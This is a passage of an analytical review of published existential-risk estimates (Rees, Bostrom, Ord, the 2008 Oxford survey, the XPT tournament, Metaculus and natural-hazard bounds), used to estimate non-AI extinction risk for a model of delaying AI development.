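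Rees gave a higher figure for a milder outcome. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he wrote that the odds were "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century. Tickell quoted this sentence in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* but disagreed, because he had more faith in human ingenuity once people recognise a problem. In Vision's interview *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely everyone would die. His 50% therefore covers global catastrophes and temporary collapses, most of which would not be existential.

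Rees's 50% estimate was not about existential catastrophe, but later writers have blurred the difference. Bostrom's 2009 chapter *The Future of Humanity* reported Rees as giving at best even odds "that we shall survive" the century. Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates (Aird 2020) lists the 50% under total risk and converts it to 0.71% a year. Using that rate as λ in Binder's example would raise the acceptable AI risk from 1% to 6.6%.

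Rees was mainly worried about individuals. In a 2003 article, he argued that ordinary citizens might acquire the destructive power that only the leaders of nuclear superpowers once held, for instance through engineered airborne viruses. If millions of people had that power, one person's error could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He suspected that society would never get that far, because smaller attacks that nobody could prevent would wear it down first. The article mentions biological and cyber threats but does not single out AI, and Rees offered no calculation for the 50%. He later expressed a similar view in CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, where he expected a "bumpy ride" through the century and thought humanity would be lucky to escape at least some catastrophic setbacks.

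In his early paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that setting the probability of existential catastrophe below 25% would be "misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and based it on the dangers of particular technologies and on indirect evidence, such as studies of how people misjudge risk. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, which suggests that people underestimate threats to themselves. But people may also give dramatic scenarios too much credence, and Bostrom found the evidence on bias ambiguous.

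The original sentence sets no time limit, so nobody could turn it into a yearly rate. Bostrom restated it in the 2009 chapter as a probability for this century. The 25% also includes the risk from superintelligence, so someone who assigned 25% to AI and nothing to any other cause would satisfy Bostrom's bound. The bound therefore sets no minimum for λ.

Bostrom also said that publication bias may affect such figures, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

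### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. The table below lists all of Ord's estimates as Aird transcribed them from the book, with percentages added.

| Cause | Chance within 100 years | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
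| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-made) risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
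| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Ord does not count natural pandemics among the natural risks, because air travel and other changes in society affect how diseases arise and spread. "Other environmental damage" includes resource depletion and biodiversity loss. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

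According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, Ord started from an initial impression of each risk and adjusted it to fit the scientific evidence, rather than treating each risk as negligible until strong evidence showed otherwise, which can dangerously underestimate emerging risks.

Ord broke down two of his estimates in the 2020 podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, from 80,000 Hours. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end human potential at about 2%. The product is 0.1%, lower than he had expected before researching the book. For AI, he combined a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Aird records no similar breakdown for engineered pandemics, unforeseen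 risks or other anthropogenic risks, which are the largest entries after AI.

In his estimates, Ord assumes that people will come to recognise these dangers and take significant steps against them. He thinks the total risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual. His figures may be too high for a model of delaying AI, because governments that could agree to pause AI might also cooperate better on biological weapons.

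Ord warns readers not to take the numbers as completely objective or precise. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin may be reasonable for asteroids, where scientists have data and established models, but it is hard to see how anyone could know the risk from unforeseen technologies that precisely.

### What remains when AI is left out

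Ord's estimates for risks other than AI add up to about 9.0%, but subtracting his 10% for AI from his total of one in six gives only 6.7%. The results differ because Ord rounded his figures and because simple addition counts some overlapping chances twice.

Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other anthropogenic risks make up 8.7 of the 9.0 percentage points of non-AI risk. The last two contribute 5.3 points, or 59% of the total. Natural risks, nuclear war and climate change together contribute about 0.2 points, and other environmental damage and natural pandemics add 0.1.

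Excluding the estimates for unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks leaves a non-AI risk of 3.7% for the century. Also excluding engineered pandemics leaves 0.3%, about one-thirtieth of the full non-AI total.

Ord's discussion of unaligned AI concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines. He does not say clearly whether the 10% includes them, which adds some uncertainty to the non-AI total. For example, a permanent dictatorship that a government maintained using AI could fall under either unaligned AI or dystopias. If it falls under dystopias, removing the AI entry would leave it in the non-AI total.

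The small entries for nuclear war and climate change also leave out their indirect effects. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another this century, which is 17 times his direct estimate for nuclear war. A war might, for example, lead states to develop new biological weapons or rush to deploy AI. He guessed that climate change indirectly adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. These amounts are already included in other entries in the table, including AI, so a modeller should not add them to the 9%.

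### How Ord thinks the risks have changed

Ord reviewed four of the risks in a 2024 talk revisiting the book, but gave no new numbers. He said the original figures were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much.

Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less likely. A commenter pointed out that scientists now expected worse damage at any given level of warming. He agreed that this looked like a serious change for the worse, and said "mixed" might be a better summary.

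Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in early 2026 and could not be renewed. A foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had also withdrawn its support. Ord had kept his original estimate low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to human extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

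He saw no clear trend in pandemic risk. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, and spending on defence against future pandemics remained disappointing, but several vaccines were ready within a year. New methods of detecting unknown pathogens and cleaning indoor air looked promising, but AI was making it easier for more people to learn how to engineer a pathogen.

These revisions barely affect the non-AI total. Even tripling the risk from nuclear war would raise it only from 9.0% to 9.2%. Engineered pandemics contribute much more to the total than nuclear war does. The talk did not address the categories of unforeseen risks and other anthropogenic risks.

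### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of blog posts that leading estimates of existential risk look exaggerated. Early posts examined climate change, and *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* turns to Ord on biological risk. It begins with Ord's argument that as biotechnology becomes available to many more people, the number who could cause a worldwide catastrophe might grow by a factor of thousands or millions, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to cause one.

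That argument gives a reason to expect the risk to rise, but it does not show how high the risk will be. Suppose today's pool carries a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per century, and the risk grows in proportion to the size of the pool. A thousandfold increase in the pool would raise the chance to one in a million, and a millionfold increase would raise it to one in a thousand, still far below Ord's one in 30. A higher starting risk could produce his figure, but it would need a justification other than the pool's growth. Estimates of unforeseen risks are even harder to support this way, since nobody can identify the pool or the weapon.

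Fodor (2020) reassessed Ord's two largest named risks in *Critical Review of The Precipice*. He put extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over the century, roughly 17,000 times below Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, and existential risk from one route to unaligned AI at 0.05%. He said that nobody should take these numbers very seriously, and that they mainly illustrated how far he disagreed with Ord. Critics disputed some of his inputs. Replacing Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics with Fodor's would lower Ord's non-AI total only from 9.0% to about 5.7%, because unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks remain.

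Some people who take existential risk seriously give much lower totals. Aird lists an estimate of 1% for this century by the philosopher William MacAskill, about a seventeenth of Ord's total. Aird also warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's figures. If so, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently.

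After Ord's 2024 talk, one commenter put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion. Another objected that such a low number requires enormous confidence in the model behind it, because giving a 1% weight to a rival model with a yearly risk of one in a million would raise the estimate more than a thousandfold. The first commenter answered that a model's predictions affect how much weight it deserves, and that the record of past wars is evidence against models with a high risk of extinction. The objection reasonably guards against false precision in very low estimates, but it does not justify any particular high estimate, such as one in 30 for pandemics.

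*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that the yearly chance of extinction may be far below 0.1%. That rate appeared in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought it was at least ten times too high. Aird left the rate out of the database because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

According to the reply, someone who finds Stern and Ng equally credible should discount the distant future at a rate much closer to Ng's. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years at Ng's rate of 0.01% a year, but only about one in 22,000 at Stern's 0.1%, so nearly all the expected future depends on Ng being right. Over a delay of only ten years, however, equal confidence in the two rates gives an average of about 0.055% a year, more than half of Stern's figure.

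Thorstad has also questioned what high estimates imply if they are correct. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* uses a model in which humanity faces the same risk r every century. If each century has value v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At Ord's estimate of one in six, the future is worth only five times as much as a single century. People who believe both that current risk is high and that the future is vast must therefore assume that the risk will fall sharply and stay low. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall unconvincing, but the paper sets aside the possibility that AI would cause one.

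Some readers considered this a serious omission, because people who expect lasting safety often expect it to come from an aligned superintelligence. One defender of Thorstad replied that nobody had shown AI could lower every risk to almost zero. He calculated that if AI permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v, which is far from astronomical. In a delay model, if AI would only halve Ord's 9% non-AI risk, waiting would forgo a risk reduction of at most 4.5 percentage points per century.

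## Estimates from surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and tournaments combine the judgements of many people, whereas Ord's and Leslie's figures each depend on one person's. Tournament organisers can also pay participants to take care over their answers. The median estimates for human extinction by 2100 in an informal 2008 Oxford survey imply a risk of about 14% from causes other than AI, while those of superforecasters in the 2022 XPT imply less than 1%.

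### The 2008 Oxford survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the answers of people who attended a conference on catastrophic risk in July of that year. Most respondents were academics who worked on such risks. The questionnaire asked for their best guess at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. These were the medians:

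| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
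| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| **All causes** | – | – | **19%** |

Subtracting the 5% for AI from the 19% total leaves 14%, or an average of about 0.16% a year, nearly twice the yearly average from Ord's table. Adding up the non-AI causes instead gives 11.6%, counting nuclear war only once because the row for all wars already includes it. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom, accounts for 5.5 percentage points of this, more than nuclear war and engineered pandemics together. Respondents thus considered AI much less dangerous than all the other causes combined, which helps explain why the early model based on this survey favoured speeding up AI.

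Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a box blank because they thought the chance was zero, and excluding them would have raised the medians. They also suspected several biases, including a tendency to judge a risk as larger when a question splits it into parts. People who choose to attend a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more worried about them than other academics are. The list of causes was incomplete, and respondents added a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroid impacts and threats nobody could specify.

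### How the XPT worked

Other fields had more careful methods. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* says that conservation biologists have improved structured ways of questioning experts, and that intelligence analysts have developed successful forecasting techniques, but that researchers have applied such methods only piecemeal. The XPT was an attempt to apply forecasting techniques to existential risk.

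The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants first made individual forecasts and wrote down their reasons, and later joined teams that discussed the questions and compiled the strongest arguments for high and low answers. Prizes went to people whose written reasons improved other participants' forecasts.

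Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. For questions about dates after 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting what others forecast. A participant might put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.5% and also predict a median of 0.05% among superforecasters and 0.6% among experts. The organisers can compare these predictions with the actual medians as soon as everyone has answered.

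Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, trace the method to John Maynard Keynes's thought experiment about a beauty contest in which judges win by guessing the other judges' choices. In their version, the organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. If both teams study the question carefully and answer honestly, a forecaster's best guess about the truth is also the best guess about the other team's answer. The method fails if the teams collude, or if everyone expects everyone else to write down an easy figure such as 1%, so Karger and his co-authors wanted rules that make these strategies impractical.

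The institute's funders worried that debating how a pathogen might kill everyone could give someone dangerous ideas. Participants therefore answered the questions about engineered and natural pathogens in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons.

### What the participants forecast

Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) and global catastrophe (more than 10% of people dying within five years). The institute gives its pathogen figures only for 2100.

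| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.01% | – | – | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 0.0018% | – | – | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
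| **All causes** | **0.01%** | **0.3%** | **1%** | **0.85%** | **3.85%** | **9.05%** |

The next table gives the medians of specialists in each subject: 13 people for nuclear weapons, seven for pathogens and about 30 for AI. The nuclear figures come from a separate summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the pathogen figures from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

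| Experts in the subject | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 0.01% | – | – | 0.85% |
| AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For all causes together, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

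The two groups disagreed much more about extinction than about catastrophe. The experts' median for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was about four times the superforecasters', but their median for extinction was 100 times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought such a catastrophe was to end in extinction, about one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. For nuclear weapons, the same calculation gives about one in 15 for the experts and one in 54 for the superforecasters. The institute suspects that the groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

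The superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war was 0.074%, close to Ord's 0.1%. Their estimate for engineered pandemics was about 330 times lower than his. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and cover more than extinction, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The pathogen medians are the least reliable in either table. Fourteen biological experts completed the survey before the tournament and seven completed the one after it, and the institute had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen. If so, part of their 1% is AI risk and should not count towards λ.

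### Two non-AI totals from one set of forecasts

The superforecasters' answers yield two very different figures for non-AI extinction by 2100. Adding the medians for the named causes gives

0.074% + 0.01% + 0.0018% + 0.0043% ≈ 0.09%

Subtracting the AI median from the median for all causes gives

1% − 0.38% = 0.62%

Averaged over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, these are about 0.001% and 0.008% a year. In Binder's model, with AI risk starting at 10% and falling by 10% a year, the best delay is about 68 years at the lower rate and about 48 years at the higher one.

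The institute asked for the total separately, because the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each give one cause a 1% chance of ending humanity and two other causes a 0.01% chance each, but each gives the 1% to a different cause. Everyone's total is about 1.02%, so the median total is too. But the median for each cause is only 0.01%, so the three medians sum to 0.03%, which is 34 times too low even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

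The mismatch in the XPT probably has other causes. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens. If forecasters ranked in the same order on every question, the same person would be the median each time, and the medians would add up as well as that person's own answers did. Forecasters may also have included other dangers in their totals, such as climate change or a technology not yet invented. Some may have written a round 1% without checking it against their other answers. This is plausible because members of the public gave vastly different answers when asked for odds instead of percentages.

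The medians for catastrophe come much closer to adding up than those for extinction. The named non-AI causes sum to 5.85%, and subtracting AI from the total leaves 6.92%. The same forecasters answered both sets of questions, so poor arithmetic in general cannot explain the larger mismatch for extinction. Individual answers about extinction differed by many orders of magnitude, and a few participants answered exactly zero. Because of this spread, the median for a cause barely reflects the views of forecasters who consider that cause the main danger.

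The mismatch is larger for 2050. Subtracting AI from the total leaves 0.27%, while nuclear weapons and other natural causes account for little more than 0.01%. Adding the full 2100 medians for both kinds of pathogen would raise the sum of the named risks to only about 0.023%, a twelfth of 0.27%. Because 2050 is the more relevant date for a delay of a few decades, a modeller needs to test both totals.

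Taken literally, the missing 0.53 percentage points by 2100 would be the risk from unforeseen or unnamed causes. It would be larger than the risk from AI and about seven times the risk from nuclear war. Ord also assigned more than half of his non-AI total to unforeseen and other human-made dangers, but he did so deliberately. In the XPT, nobody can tell how much of the difference reflects concern about unknown causes and how much comes from combining medians. The lower total is still the wrong choice for a model that aims to cover every non-AI cause, because it omits causes that had no question of their own.

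The experts' estimates for the named causes in the table add up to about 1.6%, while subtracting AI from their total leaves 3%. These figures are less comparable with one another because different specialists supplied each part.

Because estimates are correlated across topics, a modeller who takes AI risk from one group and λ from the other gets a combination that few participants would have endorsed. After the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI capable of fully replacing human labour arrives by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. These can serve as rough values of r0, the initial AI risk in Binder's model. In that model, waiting is worthwhile at the start if AI risk falls each year by more than a fraction λ(1 − r0)/r0 of its current level.

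That fraction is about 0.8% with the superforecasters' own λ of 0.008%, and about 0.6% with the experts' λ of about 0.04% and r0 of 6%. The two groups' estimates of both dangers differ severalfold, but justifying a delay would require almost the same rate of safety progress under either set of estimates. Combining the experts' λ with the superforecasters' AI risk would raise the required rate to about 4% a year.

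### Whether to trust the lower estimates

Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts and had better reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts. Within both groups, those with the best scores tended to give lower estimates for every source of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth. Among AI experts, it was 3% overall and 0.24% in the best-scoring fifth, which contained only five people.

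If skill at predicting other people's opinions correlates with skill at predicting events, these results support a low λ. Hadshar reports some evidence that it does for short-range forecasts, but this has not yet been tested for long-range ones. Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' views about equally well, and the superforecasters gained their advantage by predicting one another's. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so a simpler explanation of the scores is that they knew what their colleagues would answer without knowing more about pandemics or war.

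Reciprocal scoring can also penalize forecasters who have good reason to fear a danger that others have overlooked, if they expect the others to have noticed it too. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people with strong concerns about AI overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts. That error lowers a reciprocal score whether or not their concerns are justified.

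Four months of discussion brought the groups little closer to agreement, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger and colleagues find this hard to explain if participants weighed the evidence impartially. They think participants more likely looked for evidence to support their existing views, because they had little reason to fear that events would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

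Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Their team had about a dozen members, mostly identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted live calls to examine the disagreements more deeply. A commenter also cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the final expert medians exclude many people who signed up.

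About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about existential risk is common. A random sample of university virologists or nuclear strategists might have given lower estimates. The superforecasters are more likely to be neutral about existential risk, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years and rarely involve probabilities as small as one in a thousand.

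By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one participant's opinion.

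Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But both groups greatly overestimated the pace of progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

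Underestimating AI progress does not directly discredit the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war or asteroids. It matters more for engineered pathogens, since faster AI progress than expected could help more people design one. It also affects how well the non-AI figures fit a delay model. The forecasts for 2100 cover all possible futures, including those in which advanced AI prevents wars or makes them worse, while λ applies only as long as advanced AI is absent. Superforecasters who expected slow AI development were mostly imagining decades without advanced AI, so their figures fit a delay model better than they would if they had foreseen the progress that followed.

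The accuracy check offers little help in choosing between high and low estimates of λ. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years instead of three.

Even a perfectly run tournament might not measure such small probabilities well. Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. The statistical margins around the medians do not reflect this problem, because they show only how much the median might change with a different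 sample of similar people. The margins can be narrow even when the figure is wrong, if the forecasters agree closely.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, has kept collecting forecasts since the XPT ended. Its question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause, and in October 2025 the combined answer of about 1,800 forecasters was 1%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a critical review of the available forecasts, reported an earlier figure of 0.3%.

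The site has no comparable figure for extinction from everything except AI, and subtracting its AI forecast from its overall forecast gives an impossible answer of minus 1%. The overall forecast is 1%, but the combined forecast was 2% when lbiii (2024) asked whether AI would reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. The AI question counts a few thousand survivors as extinction, but that is unlikely to explain why its forecast is twice as high. A more likely reason, given by a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, is that different members answer different questions, so the site's figures on one topic can contradict one another.

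Metaculus members also have little incentive to answer extinction questions well. They earn points instead of money, and nobody would be left to award the points if humanity went extinct. The critical review quotes a forecaster who had heard people joke about betting low for this reason. The forecaster also thought that one of their own comments had arguably moved the site's estimates by about 10%. A 1% estimate from 1,800 people may therefore reflect much less independent judgement than the number of people suggests.

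Metaculus forecasts a much higher risk of global catastrophe than the XPT. In late October 2025, its combined forecast was 35% for *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), which covers a fall of that size within any five-year period. The XPT's medians were 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. Another Metaculus question gives a 27% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happens, would be due to AI. That leaves roughly 26% for non-AI catastrophes this century, almost four times the superforecasters' corresponding figure.

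Other questions on the site allow a rough estimate of extinction from nuclear war:

- In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters gave a 26% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to nuclear war.
- Another question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) puts the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity at 5%.
- If the population falls below 400 million, about 5% of today's level, forecasters see a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years.

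Multiplying 35% by 26% and by 5% gives a chance of about 0.46% that nuclear war kills nearly everyone by 2100. Multiplying again by 22% gives about 0.1% for extinction, which is very close to Ord's figure and near the superforecasters' 0.074%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since different people answered each question at different times. The 22% also covers collapses from any cause, including hostile AI, which might be more likely than a war to kill the survivors.

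The review's author considered none of these group forecasts reliable enough to adopt and instead gave personal estimates, while calling them poorly thought out. The non-AI estimates total about 4.9% for existential catastrophe by 2100, between the 3% implied by the XPT's experts and Ord's 9%. Unknown risks account for 3 percentage points of that total, engineered pandemics for 1, and nuclear war for 0.3.

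## Natural disasters, climate change and nuclear war

Estimates of the risk from asteroids, volcanoes, climate change and nuclear weapons can draw on fossils, physical models and decades of experience, because these threats already exist. Ord attributed only about 0.2 percentage points of his 9% non-AI total to natural disasters, climate change and nuclear war. The evidence constrains estimates of natural risk fairly tightly. For nuclear war, it is much more useful for estimating the chance that a war starts than the chance that it ends humanity's future.

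### The limit that human survival sets on natural risk

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be surprising if nature often wiped out species like ours. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this fact to limit the risk from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has identified. They put a constant yearly extinction rate μ into the survival formula, exp(−μt), and calculated how likely a 200,000-year history would be at different rates:

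- At 1 in 87,000 a year, μt = 200,000/87,000 ≈ 2.3, and exp(−2.3) ≈ 0.1.
- At 1 in 14,000 a year, μt = 200,000/14,000 ≈ 14.3, and exp(−14.3) ≈ 0.0000006.

Humanity would have had about a 10% chance of lasting this long at the first rate, and less than a one-in-a-million chance at the second. If the rate has varied over time, the same limits apply to its average.

The 10% is humanity's chance of surviving if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the true rate is that high. Someone with good independent reasons to believe the rate is 1 in 50,000 could still believe it, because humanity would have had a 2% chance of surviving. Defending a rate of 1 in 14,000 would take extraordinary evidence.

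A longer history gives a tighter limit. If a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old counts as a modern human, the 10% limit falls to 1 in 137,000. The two-million-year history of the genus *Homo* lowers it to the 1 in 870,000 quoted earlier. Using the genus favors a low estimate, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals both died out. But the lifespans of individual species suggest a similar rate. The median species on the human branch of the ape family (the hominins) lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both figures imply a yearly extinction rate of around one in a million.

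### The objection that only survivors can look back

A species can study its own history only if it has survived long enough to develop science. If that always takes a long time, every species that studies its past will find a long record of survival, even if most species like it died early. In that case, the record would make the risk of extinction from natural causes look lower than it is.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of such research. In the simplest, a species has the same chance of becoming capable each year. If this takes a million years on average, while extinction comes after 1,000 years on average, nearly all species die out first. The few that succeed do so within about 1,000 years, because hardly any last longer, so their scientists look back on a short history. A history of 200,000 years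 is therefore still strong evidence against a high extinction rate. In this model, the correction raises the limit of 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000.

The objection succeeds if science takes a fixed minimum time to develop. If no species could develop science in under 195,000 years, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, and humanity's record of survival would provide almost no evidence about the extinction rate.

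Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that a fixed minimum time had to pass before science could begin. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have less than a one-in-200-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Explaining humanity's long survival this way requires accepting those odds and also assuming that an early start to science was even less likely. They also note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so human culture evidently did not develop on a fixed schedule.

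However, a species can make art long before it can date fossils, and humans are the only species known to have developed science. Evidence from other animals is useful because it depends much less on whether humans were lucky to survive. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Both rates are well below 1 in 87,000 per year.

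### Asteroids and volcanoes

An asteroid at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which implies a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact per century. One at least five kilometres across hits about once in six million years. Astronomers have now identified the paths of 95% of the asteroids larger than a kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate from Ord of 1 in 120,000 for the next hundred years. This estimate is 24 times lower than 1 in 5,000 because the search showed that the known asteroids will miss.

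Most impacts of that size would leave survivors, so the yearly chance of extinction must be well below 1 in 12 million. Baum has proposed counting impacts by asteroids as small as 100 metres as potential global catastrophes, because so little is known about how an impact would affect modern society. These smaller impacts are far more frequent, but they affect λ only if civilisation never recovers.

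Volcanoes are harder to assess. Estimates of how often an eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 17,000 years to once in 1.1 million. If the higher frequency is right, humanity has probably lived through about a dozen of these eruptions, so they cannot usually be fatal to the species. The Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, although some researchers had earlier thought that it nearly wiped out humanity. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction. Flood basalts, enormous lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are a more plausible cause, but they begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

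Ord's estimate of the total risk from natural disasters averages one in a million a year, nearly all of it from volcanoes. This is just below the upper limit inferred from the history of *Homo*, and it seems high compared with the evidence on particular hazards. Even at this rate, natural disasters would add only 0.001 percentage points of risk over a ten-year delay.

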